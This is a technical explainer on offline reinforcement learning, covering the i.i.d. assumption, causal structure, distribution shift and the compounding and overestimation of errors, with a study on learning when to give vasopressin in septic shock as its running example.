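# Offline reinforcement learning, the i.i.d. assumption and causal structure

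## What offline reinforcement learning is and what is claimed for causality

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a decision-making rule on a fixed record of past decisions, without trying out any actions during training. The record holds the situations that an earlier decision-maker met, the actions it took and what happened next. Hospitals, web shops and robotics laboratories keep such records, often very large ones, and in many of these places learning by trial and error would be dangerous or too expensive. The new rule is useful only if it acts differently from the old one, so the situations that arise when it is used will occur in different proportions from those in the record. Most guarantees in machine learning, however, depend on training and use being alike. Some researchers think that knowledge of causes, as opposed to correlations, can help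 with this problem, but how much it helps, and under which assumptions, remains open.

### A treatment rule from hospital records

Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors treat it first with norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, and may add a second drug, vasopressin. Randomised trials give little guidance on when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tried to learn the timing from patient records. They used data on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and divided each stay into hours (120 at most). They described each hour by 14 changing measurements, covering vital signs, laboratory values and organ support, and by whether doctors had started vasopressin. A computer program then used these histories to derive a rule for when to start the drug.

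They then compared the rule with the treatment of 10,217 other patients at 227 hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, compared with the 31% whose doctors did, and typically earlier and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. So for at least 56% of patients, the rule recommends vasopressin when their doctors never gave it. Patients whose care happened to match the rule died less often, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.81.

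It is unclear whether following the rule would save lives. Kalimouttou and colleagues warn that something missing from the records may have influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, note that the study reports no use of the rule on actual patients. They also cite randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs, which put the relative risk of death at 0.95, with a margin of error that includes no effect. The study's odds ratio of 0.81 is a larger effect, equivalent to a relative risk of about 0.88 where 40% of patients die. The trials did not test this particular timing, so both figures could be right, but the gap is a reason to ask what one can learn about a new treatment rule from patients who were treated under the old one.

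*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a more recent study of another drug, reports higher expected returns for its learned policy than for clinicians. It also cautions that its analysis of which variables influence the policy is not evidence of causal treatment effects.

### States, rewards and the Bellman equation

The terms below are standard, and their definitions follow *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial that many people in the field start from.

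A *state* $s$ describes the situation at one step, here the measurements for one hour. An *action* $a$ is what the decision-maker does in that state, here starting vasopressin or not. A *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores the step. In the vasopressin study, according to Murray and colleagues, a death scored −20 and a reduction in the norepinephrine dose scored +1. The reward also included terms for blood pressure, lactate and organ failure. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The *logging policy*, also called the behaviour policy, is the one that produced the record, here the combined habits of the doctors at five hospitals. The *deployment policy* is the new policy learned from the record and intended for use.

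A *Markov decision process* puts these together with a description of the environment:

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, d_0, r, \gamma)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of states and actions, $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows action $a$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. Murray and colleagues doubt that 14 current measurements are enough to satisfy this assumption. A patient who is recovering and one who is deteriorating may show the same readings in a given hour, and the rule would then treat them alike.

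A policy and an environment between them fix the probability of every possible history, or trajectory, $\tau$:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A history begins with a randomly drawn starting state. The policy then chooses an action, the environment responds, and these two steps repeat. The *return* of a history is its discounted total reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, and the aim of reinforcement learning is to find a policy that maximizes expected return.

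Kalimouttou and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.99 per hour, so a penalty 120 hours away counts for about 30% of its full value. They also tried 0.95 and 0.90. Murray and colleagues object that all these values lean heavily towards long-term outcomes, but this is hard to accept for 0.90, at which a reward loses half its weight in under seven hours. Their better objection is that small rewards that recur every hour add up. At 0.99, a death at hour 120 lowers the return from the start by about 6 points, and half a dozen early reductions in norepinephrine would roughly offset that. A high return therefore indicates good treatment only if the reward reflects what is good for the patient.

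To choose an action now, one needs to know what it will lead to later. The *Q-function* gives this, as the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Nobody has to add up whole histories to find it, because the Q-function satisfies a recursion, the *Bellman equation*:

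$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T,\ a' \sim \pi}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

The value of starting vasopressin now is this hour's reward plus the discounted value of the next state and action, averaged over the states the patient may be in an hour from now and the actions $a'$ the policy may take there. For the best possible policy, a maximum over $a'$ replaces the average over $a'$, because that policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in the next state.

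The recursion can also be used to train $Q$. Training starts with any guess at $Q$. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm computes a target, which is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest current Q-value in $s'$. It then fits a new $Q$ to these targets and repeats. If $Q$ is a complete table and $T$ is known exactly, every round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the error halves within about 69 rounds. This guarantee no longer applies with a neural network and a finite record. The maximum also covers every action, including those that no doctor took in $s'$.

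### Online, off-policy and offline

In classic, online reinforcement learning, the current policy acts, training improves it using the resulting experience, and the improved policy acts again. Off-policy methods can also learn from steps that a different policy took. They typically store experience from earlier versions of the policy in a replay buffer and train on all of it while continuing to collect more. In offline reinforcement learning, data collection ends before training begins, and the policy first acts in its environment when it is deployed.

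As Levine and colleagues explain, one can easily turn an off-policy method into an offline one by filling its buffer with recorded data and collecting no new data. The resulting method often performs poorly because it cannot try an action it overrates and discover the error, as an online learner eventually would.

The overlapping terms can confuse newcomers. Older papers use "batch" or "fully off-policy" for what is now mostly called "offline", and "off-policy" on its own can include methods that still gather data. The 2026 thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* still distinguishes these terms before using "offline" to mean learning from a fixed dataset alone.

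### What the i.i.d. assumption guarantees

Suppose the hospitals wanted something simpler, a predictor of which patients will die, given their readings in the first hour of shock. This is supervised learning, and it has a strong theory behind it. The theory assumes that the data are *i.i.d.*, independent and identically distributed: every patient, in the sample or in the future, is a separate draw from one and the same distribution. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give a typical result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every predictor $f$ in the chosen class satisfies

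$$R[f] \le R_{\text{emp}}[f] + \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(h\left(\log\frac{2m}{h}+1\right)+\log\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}$$

The left side is the expected error on new patients, and $R_{\text{emp}}[f]$ is the error on the $m$ patients in the sample. The number $h$ measures how flexible the class of predictors is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A linear rule on 14 measurements has $h = 15$. For 3,608 patients and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.18, so a rule that errs on 10% of the sample will err on at most 28% of new patients. With a hundred times as many patients, the square root shrinks to about 0.02, so a rule with low error on the sample will also have low error on new patients.

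But it carries over only to new cases *from the same distribution*, and the distribution of outcomes in the record depends on what the doctors did. A predictor that is right about patients under the old regime may be wrong about patients under a rule that gives vasopressin to nearly three times as many of them. More data from the old regime will not help, because both sides of the inequality refer to that regime however large $m$ is. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "all bets are off" when a problem breaks the i.i.d. assumption.

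That is too strong if it means that nothing works. Online reinforcement learning breaks the assumption all the time, because changing the policy changes the data it collects. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) describes the usual workaround. The DeepQ agent, which learned to play Atari games, stored its past experience and retrained on it in shuffled order so that methods made for i.i.d. data would work. But shuffling only breaks up the sequence, so it cannot make the doctors' record look like data collected under the new rule. *A Tutorial* (2025), a survey of offline theory, explains that assumptions that are enough for supervised or online learning do not guarantee that an offline learner can find a good policy from a manageable amount of data.

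### Causal graphs, interventions and mechanisms

Predicting the effect of a new rule requires knowing more than the distribution of the recorded data. The causal approach starts with a *causal graph*, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For a single decision about vasopressin, three variables are enough: how severe the illness is ($S$), whether the patient gets the drug ($A$), and whether the patient dies ($Y$).

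$$S \rightarrow A, \qquad S \rightarrow Y, \qquad A \rightarrow Y$$

Severity influences the doctors' choice, and both severity and the drug influence survival. Here are some invented figures to go with the graph.

| Illness | Share of patients | Receive the drug | Die with the drug | Die without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Severe | 50% | 60% | 50% | 60% |

Vasopressin helps both groups. Yet in the overall record, 45% of the patients who received it died, compared with 32% of those who did not, because doctors gave it mostly to the severely ill. Someone who looked only at the correlation would conclude that vasopressin increases the risk of death.

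An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. The notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is $do(A=a)$, and in the graph it removes every arrow that points into $A$: if a protocol gives everyone the drug, severity no longer decides who gets it. The two quantities then come apart:

$$p(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_s p(s)\,p(y \mid s,a) \qquad\text{but}\qquad p(y \mid a) = \sum_s p(s \mid a)\,p(y \mid s,a)$$

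The only difference is $p(s)$ in place of $p(s \mid a)$. The left-hand formula weights mild and severe cases by their frequency among all patients, and the right-hand one by their frequency among those who happened to get the drug. With the figures above, 32.5% of patients die if everyone gets the drug and 40% die if no one does, so the sign of the effect flips. The calculation uses only the record, but the record must include severity and the graph must be correct.

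A policy is a gentler intervention than "everyone gets the drug". It leaves the arrow from $S$ to $A$ in place and substitutes a new rule for the old one. To see what else changes, write the joint distribution as a product that follows the arrows:

$$p(s,a,y) = p(s)\;p(a \mid s)\;p(y \mid s,a)$$

Each factor is a *causal mechanism*, the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. A new treatment rule replaces the middle factor. Under the *principle of independent causal mechanisms*, the other two should stay the same. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) states that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and that knowing one gives no information about the others. In the paper's example, altitude affects temperature. A dataset of Austrian weather stations will have a different mix of altitudes from a Swiss one, but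 the expected temperature at a given altitude should be much the same in both. If we instead factor the same data into temperature and then altitude given temperature, neither factor need be the same in both countries.

In the hospital example, the principle implies that a patient of given severity who gets vasopressin has the same chance of survival whether a doctor's habit or a computer's rule prompted the injection. This is a plausible assumption about hospitals, but it could fail, for instance if the new rule used up the supply of the drug or led nurses to watch some patients less closely.

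The formula for $p_\pi(\tau)$ has the same form. Changing the policy replaces $\pi$ and leaves $T$ alone, so anyone who models a problem as a Markov decision process has already assumed that the environment's mechanism stays the same when the policy changes, even if they never draw a causal graph. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) argue in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that every standard reinforcement learning setting implicitly encodes a causal model. This seems right, so the open question is what *further* causal knowledge adds, such as the structure inside $T$ or the reasons behind the logged actions.

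### The claim and its history

Few papers have discussed the idea that causality bears on offline learning. In 2019 Schölkopf observed that reinforcement learning is closer to causal research than the rest of machine learning is, because an agent that learns from its own actions sets $A$ and observes what follows, so it estimates do-probabilities directly. About learning from another policy's data, especially from a fixed batch, he remarked only that "issues of causality become subtle".

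Levine and colleagues made the link more prominent a year later. They wrote that offline learning is at its core about counterfactual queries, "what if" questions about courses of action other than those in the data, and that such queries are difficult for tools built for i.i.d. data. They cite Schölkopf for the point about the i.i.d. framework. But they call it reasonable for the first remedies to either keep the new policy close to the data or estimate how uncertain its predictions are. They then list causal inference among tools that "may find use", alongside uncertainty estimation, generative modelling, distributional robustness and invariance.

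Schölkopf and colleagues repeated the diagnosis in 2021 and added a one-sentence remedy, saying that factorising knowledge into independent causal mechanisms "can help make progress towards the offline RL setting". They give no theorem or offline experiment to support this. They also acknowledge that researchers often must first extract the causal variables from raw inputs such as pixels, disagree about which features of data reveal causal relations, and often lack good algorithms even for the cases they understand.

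"May find use" and "can help" are modest claims that would hold even if causal structure made only a small difference, or a large difference in a few problems and none in most. Neither paper claims that a causal method will beat one that simply stays near the data. Bareinboim and colleagues go much further and call causal knowledge indispensable for the tasks they study. But they count the assumptions of a Markov decision process as causal knowledge, so they differ from the earlier papers partly in how they define the term.

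The word "counterfactual" in these statements also makes the problem sound harder than it usually is. Strictly, a counterfactual question is about a case whose outcome is already known, such as whether a patient who died without vasopressin would have lived with it. An interventional question is about a future case, such as how likely the next patient in the same state is to survive if given vasopressin.

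A toy model from Schölkopf and von Kügelgen shows the difference between an intervention and a counterfactual. Let $Y = 3X + U$, where $U$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Setting $X$ to 1 for a new case gives a distribution of $Y$ centred on 3. But if an observed case has $X = 2$ and $Y = 6.5$, its noise must have been 0.5, so had $X$ been 1, $Y$ would have been exactly 3.5. The second answer requires knowing how noise enters the equation, which data on $X$ and $Y$ alone do not determine in general.

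A policy for future patients needs only interventional answers, not counterfactual ones. Schölkopf and colleagues concede in a footnote that, although practitioners may describe Q-functions as counterfactual, a Q-function models the return given the present state and $do(\text{action})$. They write that this is closer to an intervention, which is why one can estimate it from data at all. The task is easier as a result, because an offline learner does not have to reconstruct what would have happened to each patient in the record. It still has to get from $p(y \mid a)$ to $p(y \mid do(a))$, over many steps, for actions that the record may hardly contain.

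### What someone with a record has to find out

This leaves several practical questions for anyone who has a dataset like the Californian one and wants to learn a policy from it, or to judge a policy that someone else has learned. The questions below are in rough order, because whether one is worth asking often depends on the answer to the one before it.

1. Which part of the i.i.d. assumption fails? Does only the policy change, or will the environment differ as well?
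2. How fast do small errors grow once the new policy chooses the actions?
3. Does the record contain the states and actions that the new policy would visit, and if not, how close to the logging policy must it stay?
4. Did whoever chose the logged actions know something that the record omits?
5. Which inputs are causes of the outcome, and which merely go along with it?
6. If there are several datasets, from different hospitals say, which relations hold in all of them?
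7. For situations that the record lacks, is it better to lean on causal structure or to collect more data?
8. How can anyone tell whether the policy is good before it treats a patient, and how should they watch it afterwards?
9. Which of the problems that remain are beyond the reach of any causal assumption?

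## Finding which part of the i.i.d. assumption fails

A recorded history is a product of factors, and only some of them depend on the policy. For a stay of $H$ hours under policy $\pi$, with the reward now allowed to be random,

$$p_\pi(\tau)=\underbrace{d_0(s_0)}_{\text{fixed}}\;\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\;\underbrace{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}_{\text{changes}}\;\underbrace{P(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

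The first factor is the mix of patients who arrive. The last one combines the transition rule $T$ with the reward, and describes how patients respond to treatment. Only the middle factor belongs to the decision-maker. If $\beta$ is the logging policy, the fixed factors cancel when we compare how likely the same history is under the two policies:

$$\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\beta(\tau)}=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

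Each label "fixed" is an assumption about the world. A hospital that starts to admit sicker patients changes $d_0$, and one that changes its nursing routine may change $P$. Even if these assumptions hold, the record violates both parts of the i.i.d. assumption, independence and identical distribution, for different reasons.

### Why the data points are not independent

Whether the data points are independent depends partly on what we count as a data point. Single hours from the same patient are clearly not independent, since the patient's blood pressure at three o'clock is a good guide to the reading at four. If readings an hour apart have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades geometrically, the average of 120 hourly readings is only about as precise as the average of seven independent ones. The Californian record could hold up to 433,000 patient-hours, but they come from only 3,608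 patients.

Whole stays are a better choice. If the doctors' habits never change and one patient's course does not affect another's, each stay is a separate draw from $p_\beta$. Much of the theory of offline learning assumes this.

Independence between episodes fails if the logging policy was learning while the data was collected. For example, a web shop may retrain its recommender every night on the day's sales, or a doctor may stop prescribing a drug after two bad results. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Madhow, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) studies this case, in which the policy for each episode may depend on all earlier episodes.

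A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a treatment works half the time. A doctor tries it on one patient, and on a second only if the first recovers. Half the time the record then contains a single failure, a quarter of the time a success and a failure, and a quarter of the time two successes. The expected success rate in the record is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot 1=0.375,$$

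which is below the true 0.5, because a bad start ends the trial before better luck can correct it.

Madhow and colleagues separate what goes wrong here from what does not by picturing a machine with a roll of tape for every combination of time step, state and action. Before anyone collects data, each tape already holds a long string of next states, drawn independently from the same distribution. Whenever the logger reaches a combination, the machine reads the next entry on that tape and moves the tape forward. The logger's learning affects how far the machine reads each tape, but not the entries. In the example, the tape is a sequence of fair coin flips, and the bias comes only from the doctor's rule for when to stop reading.

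This picture leads to a guarantee. Madhow and colleagues estimate the transition rule and rewards from frequencies in the record, and then compute the value of a target policy $\pi$ in the estimated model. With high probability, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a term that shrinks faster, the error is at most

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_t^\pi(s,a)\;\sigma_t(s,a)}{\sqrt{n_t(s,a)}}$$

Here $d_t^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the target policy reaches state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there, and $n_t(s,a)$ is the number of times the record contains that combination. $\sigma_t(s,a)$ is the standard deviation, over the possible next states, of the expected return from the next state onwards. The proof applies an ordinary i.i.d. bound to every possible length of tape at once, which adds only a factor of the number of episodes inside a logarithm.

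The guarantee requires that, with high probability, every combination appears often enough. Good exploration on average is not sufficient. For any estimator, Madhow and colleagues construct a problem in which the logger explores well half the time and badly the other half, and the estimator is off by more than 1/2 with probability above 1/4.

They also suggest removing the dependence by finding the count $N$ of the rarest combination and keeping only the first $N$ outcomes of every combination. This is safe if one fixes $N$ in advance and the record turns out to be long enough, but less safe if $N$ depends on the results. In the doctor's record, for example, there are two outcomes to keep only when the first was a success.

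Madhow and colleagues tested how much a learning logger matters in practice by running 10,000 simulations with an exploring algorithm as the logger. They paired each run with a "shadow" dataset, in which the same sequence of policies acted in fresh episodes and so could not react to what happened in them. For a poor target policy, the learning logger seemed to push the estimates down, but the 95% intervals for both kinds of data included zero. The typical size of the error was indistinguishable between the two. The problems were small, with finitely many states, so the results do not settle the question for neural networks, but they suggest that a learning logger is less of a worry than low counts.

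Anyone who still controls the logging can make the dependence easier to handle. *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) allows each sample to be labeled with the policy that produced it. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2021), which deals with one-step decisions, requires a record of the probability of each action when the choice was made. Software can easily log these probabilities, but when doctors choose the actions, someone has to estimate them afterwards.

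### What shuffling the data repairs

Schölkopf and colleagues note that shuffling the stored steps brings training closer to the i.i.d. setting. A neural network learns from small batches. If one batch held forty consecutive hours of the same stay, the update would shift the network towards fitting that patient, and the next batch would shift it in a different direction. After shuffling, each batch is roughly a random sample of the record.

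But such a sample keeps the record's proportions of treated and untreated hours. Shuffling also doesn't add patients or the trials that a discouraged doctor never made.

Shuffling hourly records before splitting them into training and test data puts records from the same hospital stay in both sets, which makes the test error misleadingly low. The split should be by patient.

### Why the distributions differ

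Identical distribution fails because the new policy takes other actions and, as a result, visits other states. Write $d_t^\pi(s)$ for the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$. Then

$$d_{t+1}^{\pi}(s')=\sum_{s,a} d_t^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)$$

At step 0, both policies face the same patients. From the next step, the distribution of states depends on $\pi$, even though $T$ is the same for both, and the difference carries over into every later step. In the vasopressin study, the state includes whether the patient is already on the drug. Only a minority of patients received it under their doctors, but being on it would become the usual state under the learned rule.

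Levine and colleagues point to a less visible source of the difference. Training selects for actions with high estimated value, so it tends to pick actions whose value the recorded data happen to overstate.

### A shift in the inputs, with the outcome rule unchanged

The tape picture already contains the most important fact about policy shift. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, state it as a condition on the record, which they call *compliance*:

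$$P_{\mathcal D}\big(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\ \text{all earlier data}\big)=P\big(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t\big)$$

Given the current state and action, what comes next follows the environment's transition rule, and nothing earlier in the record helps predict it. The logger can follow a fixed policy, use a learning algorithm or even choose actions adversarially, as long as this condition holds.

If it holds and the environment stays the same, the distribution of the reward and next state, given the state and action, is the same under the old and new policies. This invariance doesn't depend on discovering a causal graph. Changing the policy changes how often each input to the prediction, a state-action pair, occurs, but not the relation between inputs and outcome. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

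Take a single state with two actions. The logging policy takes action 1 in 95% of cases, with a mean reward of 0.5, and action 2 in the other 5%, with a mean reward of 0.8. The mean reward in that state, according to the record, is

$$0.95\times 0.5+0.05\times 0.8=0.515$$

If a new policy always takes action 2, the mean reward in the same state becomes 0.8. A model that predicts reward from the state alone would be too low by 0.285, and more data from the old policy would only bring its estimate closer to 0.515. A model that also takes the action as an input does not need to change, because the mean rewards for the two actions are still 0.5 and 0.8.

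The remaining difficulty is estimation. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1 and the data contain 1,000 records. About 50 of them show action 2, so the standard error of the estimated 0.8 is about 0.057, compared with about 0.016 for the logging policy's own mean. Estimating the new policy's value as precisely would take about 640 records of action 2, and so nearly 13,000 records in total. If the logging policy had never taken action 2, the causal relation would be the same, but no number of records would be enough to estimate the new policy's value without some further assumption.

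When the model is too simple, its best fit depends on where the data lie. If the true relation is curved and the model is a straight line, the best line for the recorded data is not the best line for the new policy, even though the curve has not changed. A more flexible model helps, and so does giving more weight to the cases that the new policy would meet often. Both methods need some recorded data from such cases.

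All of this assumes that the full state is recorded. If the records in the earlier invented example left out severity, the death rate among treated patients would depend on whom the doctors chose to treat. A change in the doctors' policy would then change the apparent rule for outcomes, even if the drug and the patients stayed the same. The discussion of hidden causes covers exactly when the recorded and causal probabilities agree.

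Patient history missing from the recorded state can have the same effect, even if it never influenced the doctors. If recovering and deteriorating patients show the same readings, a policy that treats patients earlier may change the proportion of each among patients with those readings, which would change the typical outcome for the same recorded state and action.

Learning from past patients is therefore harmless, but using private knowledge of the present patient can invalidate the guarantee. Madhow and colleagues do not separate the two when they motivate their work. One case they want to cover is a doctor who prescribes based on prior experience and a conversation with the patient. Their definition covers the experience, because it lets each policy depend on earlier episodes. But if the conversation reveals something about the patient's prospects that the record omits, the outcomes for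 a given recorded state and action are no longer fair draws from a single distribution, and the guarantee does not apply.

### Four problems and their signs

Someone with a record may face any of the following, or several at once.

| Problem | What changes | What stays fixed | A sign of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shift | How often each action is taken in a state, and so how often later states occur | Starting states; reward and next state, given the full state and action | The new policy often disagrees with the logged actions |
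| Environment shift | Starting states, transition rule or rewards | Whichever of these mechanisms the change did not touch | Cases with the same state and action turn out differently in another year or hospital, or the mix of new arrivals differs |
| Hidden confounding | Outcomes given the *recorded* state and action, once the policy changes | Outcomes given the recorded state, the hidden variable and the action | Decision-makers name reasons that the record omits, or a randomised trial finds a different effect |
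| Missing coverage | Nothing in the environment; the record lacks cases that the new policy would produce | All the mechanisms, including those nobody has observed | Few or no records of the actions the new policy prefers, in the states it would reach |

Policy shift occurs in almost every useful application, but by itself it is the mildest of the four. It becomes serious when coverage is missing. Coverage depends on the policy, so the same data may be ample for one new policy and useless for another.

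The signs are grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove which part of the assumption fails. Suppose the record in the invented example omits severity, and in a later year doctors give vasopressin to 60% of mild cases, up from 10%. The death rate among treated patients falls from 45% to 32.5%. The cause is the change in the doctors' habits together with the hidden variable, but the fall looks like an environment shift, as if the drug or the nursing had improved. The share of patients who get the drug also rises, from 35% to 60%, which is a useful warning but does not prove which explanation is right, since the drug and the habits could have changed together.

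### The 2026 taxonomy and conflicting terms

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the lines differently. They add an observation $o$, which is what the decision-maker sees of the state, and factor a single step as

$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

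A shift can start in any of five components: the initial states, the observation mechanism, the implementation of the policy, the transition dynamics or the reward mechanism. In a hospital, a new analyser that gives a higher lactate reading for the same blood would cause an observation shift. Software that changes the policy's choices by rounding its numbers would cause an implementation shift. The taxonomy also classifies shifts by whether they happen between training and deployment, during continued interaction, or both.

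This breakdown is finer than the single row for environment shift in the table above, which is useful because an algorithm may adapt well to one change and poorly to another. Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard algorithms in a simulated grid and changed one component after 250 of 400 episodes, while the algorithms went on learning. When the obstacles began to move, DQN scored 0.84 out of 1 on their measure of adaptation, its best result among the five changes, while PPO scored 0.39, its worst. The experiment had only five runs per condition, with wide variation, and did not test offline learning. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust a claim that a method is "robust to distribution shift" if the claim does not name the shift.

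However, the taxonomy leaves out the usual case for a fixed record. Wibowo and colleagues count something as a distributional shift only if one of the generating mechanisms changes, and they treat updates to a policy's parameters as ordinary learning. They state that the gap between a dataset and the states a learned policy visits, which the table calls policy shift, is not a shift in their sense, and they leave it to future work. Their own "policy-implementation shift" concerns things like numerical precision.

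Levine and colleagues use the term in nearly the opposite way. They call distributional shift the fundamental challenge of offline learning, and say it arises because the learned policy visits different states and because training searches for high returns, even when the environment stays the same. Jin and colleagues likewise use "distribution shift" for the difference between the recorded trajectories and those of the optimal policy. Both usages are valid, but readers can easily misapply a result from one paper to another, since a method that handles new dynamics may not help with poor coverage.

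Wibowo and colleagues report another usage, from work in which the learner trains inside a model of the environment. There, the ratio of trajectory probabilities has two parts. "Policy shift" compares the policies, and "model bias" compares the learned dynamics with the real ones. They point out that model bias can arise from an inaccurate model even if the environment has not changed.

The term "spurious correlation" is also easy to misread. In causal work it usually means that an input is correlated with the outcome without causing it. Jin and colleagues use it for a purely statistical effect. Suppose several actions are equally good and the dataset contains one of them only once. A lucky result can make that action look best, so the learned policy chooses it because its estimate is too high. The policy and the error are correlated because both come from the same data, even though no variable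 is missing and no causal arrow is reversed.

Data may not show which mechanism has changed. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees its position through an accurate camera. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera is mirrored. It sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, although both the starting probability and the camera have changed. The agent could detect the mirroring once it moves, but an offline learner cannot make a test movement before deployment. Wibowo and colleagues leave open when one can identify the source of a shift from observed data.

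## How a change of policy turns small errors into failure

Suppose the hospital and its patients stay the same and only the treatment rule changes. A learner that is nearly right about the recorded cases may still do badly when it chooses the treatments itself, even if the record fully describes every patient's state and the causal graph is correct. One mistake can lead to states where more mistakes follow, training can favour actions whose value the learner has overestimated, and planning can exploit flaws in a learned model of the environment.

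### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The simplest case is imitation, which should be easier than reinforcement learning because the learner is given the right answers. Each state in the record comes with a label for the best action, and the learner only has to copy. Say it picks a wrong action in a fraction $\epsilon$ of states like those in the record, and then acts on its own for $H$ steps. Ross and colleagues (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, derived bounds that Levine and colleagues restate in terms of the expected number of mistakes, $\ell(\pi)$:

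$$\begin{aligned}\text{trained on the logging policy's states:}\quad & \ell(\pi)\le C+H^2\epsilon\\ \text{trained on the learner's own states:}\quad & \ell(\pi)\le C+H\epsilon\end{aligned}$$

If we ignore the constant $C$, which appears in both bounds, a 1% error rate over 100 steps gives $H^2\epsilon = 100$ and $H\epsilon = 1$. A policy that takes 100 actions cannot make more than 100 mistakes, so the offline bound of 100 guarantees nothing in this case.

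The square arises because each of the $H$ steps carries a risk $\epsilon$ of a first mistake, and a first mistake can spoil all the steps that remain. Suppose that one wrong action takes the policy into unfamiliar states, where it gets everything wrong from then on. The expected number of mistakes is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right)\approx 37$$

At an error rate of 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. In a hospital, a rule that gives a drug too late may leave the patient in a condition that the doctors in the record never allowed to develop, so the data contain no examples of how to treat it. If the record contains many such patients, or if they tend to recover anyway, mistakes need not compound and the total stays close to $H\epsilon$.

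Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, achieves the linear bound by letting the learner act. It runs the learned policy, gets the right actions from an expert for the states that the policy reaches, and retrains with these examples added. It outperformed earlier approaches on a car-racing game, with a human as the expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. But DAgger can't be used with only a fixed record, because it requires running the policy and asking an expert about the new states.

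Levine and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat off topic for their tutorial because it is about imitation. An offline reinforcement learner can learn from rewards, which an imitator does not have. However, they cite a proof that in the worst case no offline reinforcement learning method can avoid an error that grows with the square of the horizon.

### Actions that look better than they are

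Reinforcement learning adds a problem that imitation does not have. The training targets for a Q-function include a maximum over all actions in the next state, even those that nobody took there. The Q-values of those actions are guesses based on other cases, and the maximum tends to pick guesses that are too high.

Take a state with ten actions, all with a true value of 0. Let each estimate have an independent error from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. Now let this happen at every backup, that is, every time the algorithm computes targets from next states. If $b_k$ is the average bias of the targets after $k$ rounds, then

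$$b_{k+1}=0.99\,(b_k+1.54),\qquad\text{which approaches}\qquad \frac{0.99\times 1.54}{1-0.99}\approx 152$$

The algorithm would end up estimating a return of about 152 in an environment with no rewards. Half of this bias builds up in the first 69 rounds. If the next action were chosen without using the estimates, the errors would average out and there would be no bias.

The calculation assumes that errors are equally large everywhere, independent across actions and redrawn in every round. It also assumes that each fit averages over many next states and that data never correct the errors. Real errors are usually smaller for actions with many records, and the bias shrinks in proportion to the size of the errors. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would approach 15. Errors also tend to be similar for similar actions, which reduces the bias. If all ten actions shared the same error, taking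 the maximum would add no bias. But a neural network that raises its estimate for one action may also raise the estimates that later serve as targets, and then the values can grow without limit.

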